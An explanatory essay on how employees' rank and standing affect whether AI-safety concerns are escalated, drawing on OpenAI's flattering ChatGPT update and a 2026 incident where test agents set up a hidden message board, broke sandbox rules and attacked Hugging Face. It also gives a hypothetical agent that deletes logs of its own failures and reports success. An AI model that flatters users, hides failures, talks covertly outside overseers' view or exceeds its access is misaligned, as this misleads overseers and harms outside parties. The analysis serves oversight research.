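# How rank and standing inside AI companies affect which safety concerns are investigated

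## What happens to a safety concern inside an AI company

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each model during training, before release and after release. Their staff find anomalies, which are behaviors that depart from what the developers expected and may point to a safety problem. For example, a model may flatter a user who needed to hear bad news, or find a way to score well on a test without doing the task. An anomaly may also come from an ordinary software bug, and it can be hard at first to tell a bug from a safety problem.

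Investigating an anomaly takes skilled people's time, so somebody has to choose which ones to investigate. That person often has not seen the behavior and relies on a colleague's report. How much does the choice depend on who the colleague is, and how much on the strength of the evidence? Researchers have studied versions of this question in ordinary workplaces for decades. The evidence from AI companies is recent and thin, and some of it concerns OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT that a few expert testers had thought felt slightly off. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, weeks after OpenAI had seen warning signs.

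### One anomaly, start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in their first year at a company leaves an unreleased coding model running overnight to clear out old files. The model works as an agent, carrying out many steps on its own and then writing a summary. The next morning, the engineer reads 200 transcripts and finds that in 3 of them the agent deleted the log lines recording its own failed commands, then wrote that everything had gone well. It may have been hiding its failures, or it may have taken "old files" to include logs.

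The engineer noticed the problem by accident, but other people look for problems as part of their job. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's experienced model designers spend time with each new model before launch, in sessions that staff call "vibe checks", while colleagues run fixed sets of test questions and small trials with real users. OpenAI has also used AI models to search user conversations for misbehavior, and they flagged some cases that the users seemed not to have noticed. Outside testers have mostly worked through an external interface before release, so they could not see a company's internal agents. That has begun to change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), describes how an employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking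 part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

An engineer who notices a problem can report it or say nothing. OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee report potential violations of it through a "Raising Concerns Policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, gave OpenAI 25% for speak-up culture and noted that the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The grade applies to the written framework, and staff may behave better or worse than it suggests. The policy covers violations of the framework and complaints about how the company carries it out, and a few missing log lines may not look like either.

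Suppose the engineer tells their manager. The manager can escalate the concern, meaning pass it to someone with more authority to investigate or act. But the manager hasn't read the transcripts, and will probably summarize them as something like "agent cleaned up some logs it shouldn't have". That leaves out the one interesting fact, which is that the missing lines all recorded failures. Someone then triages the reports, meaning they decide which ones get scarce investigation time and in what order, and they judge this one by the manager's summary.

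OpenAI has since left less room for this kind of judgment on the most severe alarms. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes monitoring software that pages staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The company is also drawing up a list of model behaviors that must be escalated, whether software or an employee spots them. For outside testers, the options that Charnock and colleagues set out range from having no formal escalation procedure to taking concerns to a designated senior safety employee, the company's board or a government body.

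If triage goes well, people with the right skills start work. For the invented anomaly, an alignment team (researchers who study whether a model behaves as its developers intend) might rerun the 200 jobs with an explicit order to leave logs alone, and check whether earlier versions of the model did the same thing. A security team would want to know what else the agent could have deleted. Each team could reasonably think the other should handle the matter. OpenAI acknowledges in its plans for future incidents that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that alignment, safety, security and post-training staff may need to work together to understand it.

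Someone then closes the concern by ordering a fix, delaying a launch, accepting the risk or dropping the matter. Closing it well requires a decision right, the recognized authority to make a given decision, and companies do not always settle in advance who holds it. After the incident, OpenAI promised, among other changes, to clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve its return to service. Above the working teams, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the whole arrangement. Many concerns presumably never reach these people. They lapse without a decision when a manager goes on leave, a ticket sits in a queue or a newer model replaces the one in question.

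Closing a concern also includes telling the engineer what happened. Rosen's *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, a review for workplace psychologists, treats this as a separate step and finds that researchers have studied it much less than the earlier ones. The existing studies show that people speak up more after their ideas win support and less after their ideas are rejected, though a considerate explanation softens the effect. The way a company closes one concern can therefore affect whether employees raise others.

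### Status, power and speaking up

Rank in a company combines status and power, which Magee and Galinsky (2008) distinguish in *Social Hierarchy*. Status is the respect others grant a person or group, and in working organizations it mostly depends on how competent they seem. Power is control over resources that others value. A researcher who caught a famous flaw last year has status, so colleagues open the transcript when the researcher writes "this looks odd" in a shared channel. Someone who can stop a training run has power. OpenAI's leadership used this kind of power in August 2026, when the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

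A formal title can bring power, status, or both. A researcher famous for catching an earlier problem may have no staff or computing budget, so everyone agrees with the warning but nobody acts on it. A launch manager may control the release date even though few engineers respect their technical opinions. Low-ranking employees can also have power when a supervisor depends on their technical knowledge, as with an engineer who is the only one who understands the monitoring system. Status depends on how other people see someone, and Magee and Galinsky point out that an accomplishment nobody notices does not change it. An employee may therefore have been right about three earlier models and gained no status because nobody reads their team's work.

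MacMillan et al. (2020) define voice as speaking up at work about risks, opportunities or things to improve when one could have kept quiet. If the engineer proposes a better tool for reading transcripts, that is promotive voice. Asking the company to stop using the agent until someone explains the deletions is prohibitive voice, which warns of harm or asks for something to stop. Nearly all safety concerns are prohibitive, and listeners take this kind of voice worse. They readily see the good intention behind a suggestion, but a warning can strike them as complaining or cynicism.

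The distinction between suggestions and warnings comes from Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh, who surveyed 239 employees and their supervisors in China. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2013), a sense of duty to improve things strongly predicted suggestions, while warnings depended most on psychological safety. The survey cannot establish cause, and its participants were not AI researchers, but the results suggest that a company can receive many suggestions from junior staff and still get few warnings from them.

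Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing with the boss. The term in this sense comes from Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). A lab team has it if a new member can post "I think I misconfigured last night's safety test, the results may be worthless" and expect help. Psychological safety is different from friendliness. In a passage quoted in Boston University's *Psychological Safety*, Edmondson warns that members of a close-knit group can become less willing to disagree, and describes psychological safety as confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up.

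Where that confidence is missing across a whole organization, the result may be organizational silence, in which people withhold concerns because they expect speaking up to hurt them or change nothing. For example, contractors who grade a model's answers might all see it encourage users to stop their medication, yet none of them report it because the last four reports got no reply. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who named the phenomenon, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. In Morrison and Milliken's own interviews, 85% of employees had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The sample was 40 full-time employees in various industries, according to Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, so the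 figure shows little more than that the experience is common.

Some people keep quiet because they are afraid, and others because they expect nothing to change. Rosen cites evidence that the second reason may be more common. The two problems need different remedies. An anonymous hotline helps a frightened contractor somewhat, but does very little for one who has stopped expecting a reply.

### Three sources of standing

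If the head of research had found the deleted log lines, their seniority would probably have kept the manager from summarizing the finding in one careless sentence. If the finder were still in their first year but worked on the company's best-known alignment team, the same message would likely travel further than one from customer support, because people associate that team with real discoveries. Magee and Galinsky apply their definitions to groups as well as individuals, so a junior member of a prestigious team can benefit from the team's standing before earning their own.

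A concern's standing also depends on the kind of evidence behind it, whoever raises it. A measurement, such as "in 3 of 200 jobs the agent deleted records of its own failures", can carry more weight than an impression, such as "it feels as if this model is covering for itself", even if the impression comes from someone who has spent a thousand hours with such models. In the 2025 ChatGPT release, the doubters were experienced specialists, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, read OpenAI's account as showing that the company favored automated tests and user trials over their judgment. Their rank may have had nothing to do with it. Until then, OpenAI had been willing to block a launch over certain safety test results, but had used its measures of problems such as deception mostly to track progress. Afterwards it committed to blocking launches over qualitative signals too, even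 when the numbers look good.

There are decent reasons to trust a test result more than an impression. Other people can rerun a test, but impressions are hard to pin down. The AI newsletter Interconnects explains that weird models are common during development, that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with one, and that testers can talk themselves into either view. An impression has little to support it besides the reputation of the person who had it, so seniority and team prestige probably count most where the evidence is softest. New kinds of anomaly tend to produce soft evidence because nobody has yet built a test for them. This also makes the three sources hard to tell apart in practice, since a company may set aside a junior tester's hunch because the tester is junior or because it is a hunch.

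### How small differences add up

Nobody in this chain needs to be especially prejudiced for standing to have a large effect. Suppose that a concern has to clear three steps before work on it begins: the person who noticed says something, a manager passes it on, and whoever does triage opens an investigation. If it clears each step with probability 0.9, it clears all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. At 0.7 per step the result is 0.343, or 34%. (Each probability is the chance of clearing a step given that the concern got that far, so the multiplication is valid even if the steps influence one another.)

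In counts, take 100 concerns from people of high standing and 100 equally well-supported ones from people of low standing. The numbers are invented.

| | High standing (0.9 per step) | Low standing (0.7 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 100 | 100 |
| Voiced | 90 | 70 |
| Passed on | 81 | 49 |
| Investigated | 73 | 34 |

A manager who passes on 18 of 20 concerns from senior staff and 14 of 20 from junior staff would probably not feel they were being unfair, and might not notice the gap in a year. But when gaps of this size occur at every step, a junior employee's concern is less than half as likely to be investigated as a senior employee's. If a company persuaded junior staff to speak up as readily as everyone else but changed none of the later steps, the chance that their concerns are investigated would rise only from 34% to 44%.

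Extra witnesses help more, at least in theory. If three people of low standing notice the same anomaly and each has an independent 34% chance of getting it investigated, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%, roughly the same as for one well-placed colleague acting alone. But their chances may not be independent. If all three answer to the same manager, they may in effect have one chance between them.

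The concerns being compared also need to be equally well-supported. Senior people may check their concerns more carefully before raising them, or may have learned which oddities are worth raising. If so, some of the gap in investigation rates between senior and junior staff reflects good judgment by the people doing triage, and removing that part would send investigators after more false alarms. A study that counts whose concerns get investigated without grading the evidence behind them cannot distinguish good judgment from deference to rank.

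### Hindsight and missing records

Nearly all the evidence on this subject has two problems. The first is that people remember the warnings that came true. The second is that investigators search the files for earlier signs after an accident, and at a company where odd behavior is routine they will usually find some. If a company logs 300 concerns in a year and drops 200, and one of those 200 turns out to have described the cause of a serious accident, everybody will read that one carefully. Hardly anyone will go back to the other 199, most of which may have deserved to be dropped. OpenAI made this point about itself, fairly but also conveniently, when it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

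A better test would follow up a sample of dropped concerns, including those that no accident followed. If concerns from junior staff proved right noticeably more often than those from senior staff, that would be evidence that triage had been too strict with junior staff. The company would need to keep records of dropped concerns and be willing to reexamine them.

It also requires concerns that somebody wrote down, and concerns that people keep to themselves leave no record. In the table above, someone who examined only the triage desk's files would find that it opened 90% of the high-standing concerns it received and 70% of the low-standing ones. The files would omit the 51 low-standing and 19 high-standing concerns that never reached the desk. Records can even be misleading. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts how Edmondson compared drug errors across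 eight hospital units in 1996, expecting fewer where nurses thought well of their unit and its manager, but found more. Edmondson explained that a recorded error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Eight units is a small sample, but the same reasoning applies to AI companies. If contractors file no concerns for a year, the models may have behaved well or the contractors may have given up on reporting, and finding out which means asking the contractors.

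## What company incident reports show

OpenAI has twice explained in public how it handled early signs of trouble in its models, first after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, and again after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The accounts are hardly neutral, since OpenAI was writing about its own failures, but they give dates and describe what staff noticed and what the company did next. Journalists have since reported some of what OpenAI left out.

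### The flattering update

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had been revising its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

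Most of the results before launch looked good. The new version did well on fixed sets of test questions, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in a small A/B test that compared it with the old version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered people could still pass them. But some of the company's model designers said after hands-on testing that the new version "felt" slightly off.

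The testers did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Other people at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had yet turned that work into a test that a new version had to pass. OpenAI does not mention anyone connecting the testers' vague unease about the new version with their colleagues' specific concern about sycophancy before launch.

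OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective comments. It chose to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see problems with the model's behavior, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

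### Impressions against numbers

OpenAI's account gives little reason to think that the company overruled the testers because of their standing. They were experienced, and the company had given them this job because automated tests miss things. Nothing in the account suggests that the people who approved the launch looked down on them. But the testers had no numbers to support their concerns, while the case for launching had plenty.

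The lack of a number can't fully explain why the testers' concerns didn't stop the launch. OpenAI was not yet letting its measures of deception block a launch, and it might well have treated a measure of sycophancy the same way, even one showing that the new version agreed with users' false statements 30% more often than the old one. The testers had no authority over the model's personality, and no rule required anyone to wait for their approval.

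Their complaint was also hard to act on. If a tester had written "it agrees with me when I'm wrong, and here are six examples", colleagues could have checked the claim in an afternoon, whatever they thought of the tester. OpenAI does not say whether anybody had such examples or asked for them.

The favorable numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on a reward based on the same kind of ratings. Users were likely to approve of a model that flattered them, so the A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem.

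Some invented figures show how much a positive A/B test should ease testers' concerns. If one update in ten has a serious behavior problem, and testers complain about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones, then an update they complain about has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%, chance of being bad. If 90% of good updates and only 30% of bad ones pass the A/B test, a positive result lowers that chance to 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.243), or about 9%, and launching starts to look reasonable. But if the defect is flattery, the bad update passes as often as a good one, and the chance stays at 23%. A manager who took the test at face value would have underestimated the risk by more than half. The real figures would depend on how often OpenAI's testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out fine, which the company has not disclosed.

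Rank could still have mattered in a way that OpenAI's account would not reveal. OpenAI might well have delayed the release if a senior executive had tried the new version and said that it felt off, but the company does not say which executives tried the model, if any did. On the available evidence, OpenAI seems to have given low standing to conversation with the model as a method, though it may have respected the people who used that method.

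### The trail to Hugging Face

The record of the Hugging Face incident is longer and involves more people. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training new research models and measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, and many were supposed to have no internet access. They began using an internal store of software packages as a message board to leave notes for one another. OpenAI's staff had several chances to understand what was happening before the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

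| Date (2026) | What staff learned | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not say | 46 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
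| July 5 | After an outage late on July 4, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software store | They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaw; tests resumed on July 7 | 6 |

The May sighting is the most interesting entry on the question of rank, but OpenAI gives it a single sentence in its technical report and doesn't say there which team it was, how senior its members were or whom they told. They may have kept the observation to themselves as a curiosity, told a manager who let it drop, or told security staff who had more urgent work. If the team never passed it on, nobody else judged their concern, and their standing could only have mattered through how they expected others to react.

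In some of its training, OpenAI deliberately lets agents delegate work and talk to one another, so an employee who saw one agent leave a note for another might have assumed that somebody had turned this feature on, or thought the behavior was clever. Unauthorized internet access is harder to explain innocently, but training environments have bugs, and the team may have thought this was one.

On June 27 software raised the alarm, so there was no junior employee to disregard. The responders connected the activity to the right test, ExploitGym, and found the message board. They then had to decide whether the activity was dangerous, which was difficult because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. OpenAI also runs ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to see everything a model can do.

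The rank of the people making the decision may have mattered more here than the rank of whoever raised the alarm. June 27 was a Saturday, and an on-call engineer who stopped a test of the company's most capable research model would have to explain the lost time to senior researchers on Monday. Letting the test run would usually require no explanation. A head of security would feel less of that pressure. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not say how senior the on-call staff were, whether they consulted anyone or what they thought would happen if they stopped the test.

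Senior people were involved by July 5, but OpenAI writes that the message board, and the importance of agents communicating with one another, "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the other team had seen it in May, but the people with the power to keep the tests shut did not know about it. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Accident researchers use the term "structural secrecy" for cases where the division of labor and the reporting lines keep information from the people who need it.

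This also weakens novelty as an excuse. By July 5 the message board was about eight weeks old. It was new to the leaders because nobody had told them about it, or because whoever did had not made clear why it mattered. It would still be unfair to expect anyone to have recognized the problem in May, since OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorization.

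The leaders therefore dealt with the problem they could see, a flaw in purchased software. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer on July 6 and put a rebuilt store into service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests started again on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's account of that week mentions incident responders but no alignment researchers, who might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone kept looking for other agents. It also doesn't name the person who approved the restart.

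Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data had leaked. Nobody had yet linked the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm, this time about unusual activity in the company's research systems, and on July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI machine.

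OpenAI then acted quickly. It stopped the test, disclosed its involvement on July 21, and by July 25 had halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. Staff across the company worked on the response and reported to executives throughout. The evidence was now overwhelming, and another company held half of it, so an employee would not have needed much of a reputation to be taken seriously.

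OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26, and they differ slightly about blame. In the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its shorter account for the public, it wrote "should have". It added that the incident was partly due to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment, meaning signs that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI is more candid about this in the shorter account, and its explanation there fits the dates, because it had information in May and June that its leaders could have used in July.

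### Two employees who wrote to executives

OpenAI's August report left out that, months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman saw the messages and reported the exchange in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

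A Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), gives more detail. The two employees said the company took no extra precautions after their warning. They said colleagues had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that each time the company ignored them or moved too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for them and had already slowed some of its development work. He conceded that it needed to improve its safety practices faster.

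The two employees' concern reached the executives without any manager weakening it in a summary, and the executives themselves wrote back. Their reported answer was about the release date, and it did not dispute the facts or question the employees' knowledge. A more senior author might have received the same reply. The employees had no power over the schedule and had to persuade someone who did, while an executive with the authority to withhold a model from testing could have done so without persuading anyone.

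The Times saw the emails, so its account of what the employees wrote is fairly reliable. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees, who are anonymous. It is also unclear which tests they meant. OpenAI later disclosed that it had not been running its chain-of-thought monitoring, software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, on the tests that led to the break-in. The company estimates that its current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The lapse looks damning in hindsight because employees had complained about missing monitoring, but a complaint that general would fit many possible accidents.

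Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, other staff had already taken worries about OpenAI's security to its leaders and board, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some of those employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They were worried about outsiders stealing the company's technology, not about odd behavior in a model. But in both cases employees took their concerns to the people in charge without success, so giving junior staff a direct line to executives may not be enough. Staff may also wonder whether they will be punished for speaking up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three people whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 said it was punishing them for being outspoken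 about safety or for working with outside researchers, which the company denies.

### A bug report that needed friends

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a case involving outside researchers. In September 2026 researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, found a flaw in OpenAI's software. The flaw would let an attacker who had already compromised a device read a ChatGPT user's entire private chat history. The researchers reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but no one acted on the report. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, then contacted friends at OpenAI and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They answered promptly, and the report went to the right engineers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has since fixed the flaw and paid the team $500.

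This comes close to an experiment. The flaw, and presumably the evidence for it, stayed the same after Wardle called on friends. Only the way the report was delivered and the people vouching for it changed. But this is one case, told by one side. The bounty program may just have had a long queue, and somebody might have reached the report a week later. The friends may also have been using good judgment, if they knew from experience that Wardle's findings tend to be right. That would be a sensible way to sort a queue, but a stranger who had found the same flaw would still have been waiting while users were exposed.

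People who knew how to reach Stuckey were not always taken seriously at first. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems using a model made by Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI at first questioned their methods. In messages seen by the Times, Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was pitiful how much effort the researchers had put into making the point. Stuckey later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. One of them thought the company was simply angry with them. Embarrassing a security team puts outsiders in an awkward position whatever their rank, and the same may be true for employees who embarrass a launch team.

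In a counterexample from the same weeks, OpenAI announced at the end of September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. According to the employees, executives had put the release date ahead of a warning in the spring. The researchers who objected to Astra may have had more standing or stronger evidence. OpenAI had also just been through a public disaster, and a company in that position will listen to people it would have put off six months earlier. Anyone who compares how a company treated two concerns has to check whether an accident happened between them.

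### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's models broke into other people's systems. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which models left their test environments and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge, according to 凤凰网.

If those companies really did not know what their models were doing, then probably nobody had raised a concern for a manager to dismiss, and the failure came earlier, when staff did not notice the signs. But an engineer may have seen something odd in a log and said nothing, as the team at OpenAI may have done in May.

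Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's trouble prompted the other companies to review their own records, though the timing alone cannot prove it. If so, a rival's public embarrassment started those reviews, and no employee had to win an argument for them first. Such outside pressure is effective at getting companies to read old logs, but they can't plan on it.

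### What the reports leave out

OpenAI's technical report gives the time of the agents' first message on the board as 17:06 UTC on May 12, but it describes the people involved only as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders". This is defensible, because engineers who expect to be named in a public report will be less frank with investigators, and the report's stated purpose is to draw technical lessons. But a company could give job levels without giving names. Without job levels, a reader can't tell whether the team in May consisted of new hires or of the company's best-known researchers.

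OpenAI has not yet reported most of what its people did. It says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, including the practices that shaped its response before the break-in. That review may answer the questions about May and June, but the company will decide whether to publish it.

OpenAI has also decided when to publish. Two days after its first disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). About two weeks after that disclosure, OpenAI researchers revealed that the agents had exploited a flaw in the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The full technical report took another three weeks. Some of the delay was surely honest, because the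 attack was complicated and investigators were still learning about it. But the August report did not disclose that anyone had complained about monitoring, and the two employees' emails became public only because the Times obtained them.

Lawyers probably had a say in the report as well. OpenAI hired outside counsel for the response, and the security company CrowdStrike worked partly in support of those lawyers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in the same week as the technical report. A company in that position has little reason to record that a named manager dismissed a warning.

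Outside investigators could in principle fill the gap, and OpenAI gave three of them access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in total, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

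However, Wijk and colleagues were studying the agents. Their work is good evidence about how the agents reasoned, but it contains almost nothing about how OpenAI's employees reasoned. They concentrated on July 7 to July 13, which excluded the sighting in May, and their scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. It was therefore not their task to ask who had known what, or why the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public, and it commented on the emphasis and tone of their draft. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

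The published evidence suggests that rank played a modest part in these two cases. People missed problems because the behavior was new, because neither a flattering personality nor a message board between agents fell into a category that automatically stopped work, and because executives wanted to release models on time. Any of these could also have kept people from acting on a senior person's warning. But higher rank might well have helped in May. A famous researcher who had seen the message board would probably have mentioned it to someone in charge of incident response, informally if not in a report, and the leaders might then have understood what they were looking at on July 5.

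The team that saw the message board in May presumably wrote to someone about it, and OpenAI may still have those messages. Several state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its internal documents about the incident, so a court or an investigator may eventually learn what the team wrote and who replied.

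## What current and former staff say

OpenAI's incident reports leave out people's job levels, but employees who speak in public usually give theirs, along with whom they told and what happened next. Many say that their company ignored them, which can mean that nobody with the authority to act on the concern considered it, or that managers considered it and rejected it, rightly or wrongly. Punishment is a separate complaint, because a company can punish an employee and still take their advice.

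A well-known researcher can often bring an unheard concern to the right person with one message. But if managers have already understood the concern and disagreed with it, that researcher may get no further than the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring.

### Concerns that got stuck

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualized pictures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report a danger, lists Jones in its published collection of cases among those who tried internal channels first. Jones then took the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to the Senate. Microsoft never withdrew the product, though it has since updated some safety features. OpenAI, whose model made the pictures, responded with a public acknowledgement.

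The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, the company's chatbot, because it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people told the newspaper that the reviewers' director removed the recommendation from the assessment and played down the risks. The director replied that the edits had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether an experiment should go ahead. Google released Bard in March 2023.

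The director heard the reviewers' concern, but it is less clear whether the executives above the director did. A manager may have rejected the concern without the next level up ever hearing it. If the director's account is right, the edits were ordinary quality control. Either way, someone else had the final say over the reviewers' document, even though they had the expertise and had been assigned the work.

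Most of the people in AIWI's collection with less standing than these reviewers are unnamed. More than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, who label and grade what a model produces, reported in 2025 that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team had raised the danger internally and nobody acted. That team had two or three people for most of the year. AIWI did not ask any of the companies in its collection for their side.

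### Concerns that leaders knew about and rejected

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and led its Superalignment team together with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The team's job was to find out how to control AI far more capable than people before anyone built it. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

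Leike's complaint was partly about computing power. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to Superalignment, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Leike as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute". In Magee and Galinsky's terms, Leike had plenty of status but too little power. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders left. The evidence does not fully support Lawfare's conclusion that the company had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, since executives can take a risk seriously and still give the computing power to another team. But a team short of computing power would struggle to investigate an anomaly properly, even if a senior person had found it.

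Other safety staff left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He said they had not coordinated their departures and were "individually giving up". Gizmodo's timeline of later departures includes Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for such AI, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health. Another team, Mission Alignment, lasted until February 2026.

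David Robinson left OpenAI in the fall of 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches and, after three and a half years, counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that a company that works this way is bound to have failures, and that they get bigger as the models become more capable.

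According to the summary of the essay in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that new rules alone would not be enough. Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with backup systems to catch human error. This is a complaint about how the company works, not a claim that a manager buried a particular report. OpenAI spokesman Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

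### Jacob Coxon and the people who agreed with him

The most widely read resignation of 2026 came from a fairly junior employee, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On September 8 he announced that he was leaving the industry and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. That makes a financial motive hard to argue, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

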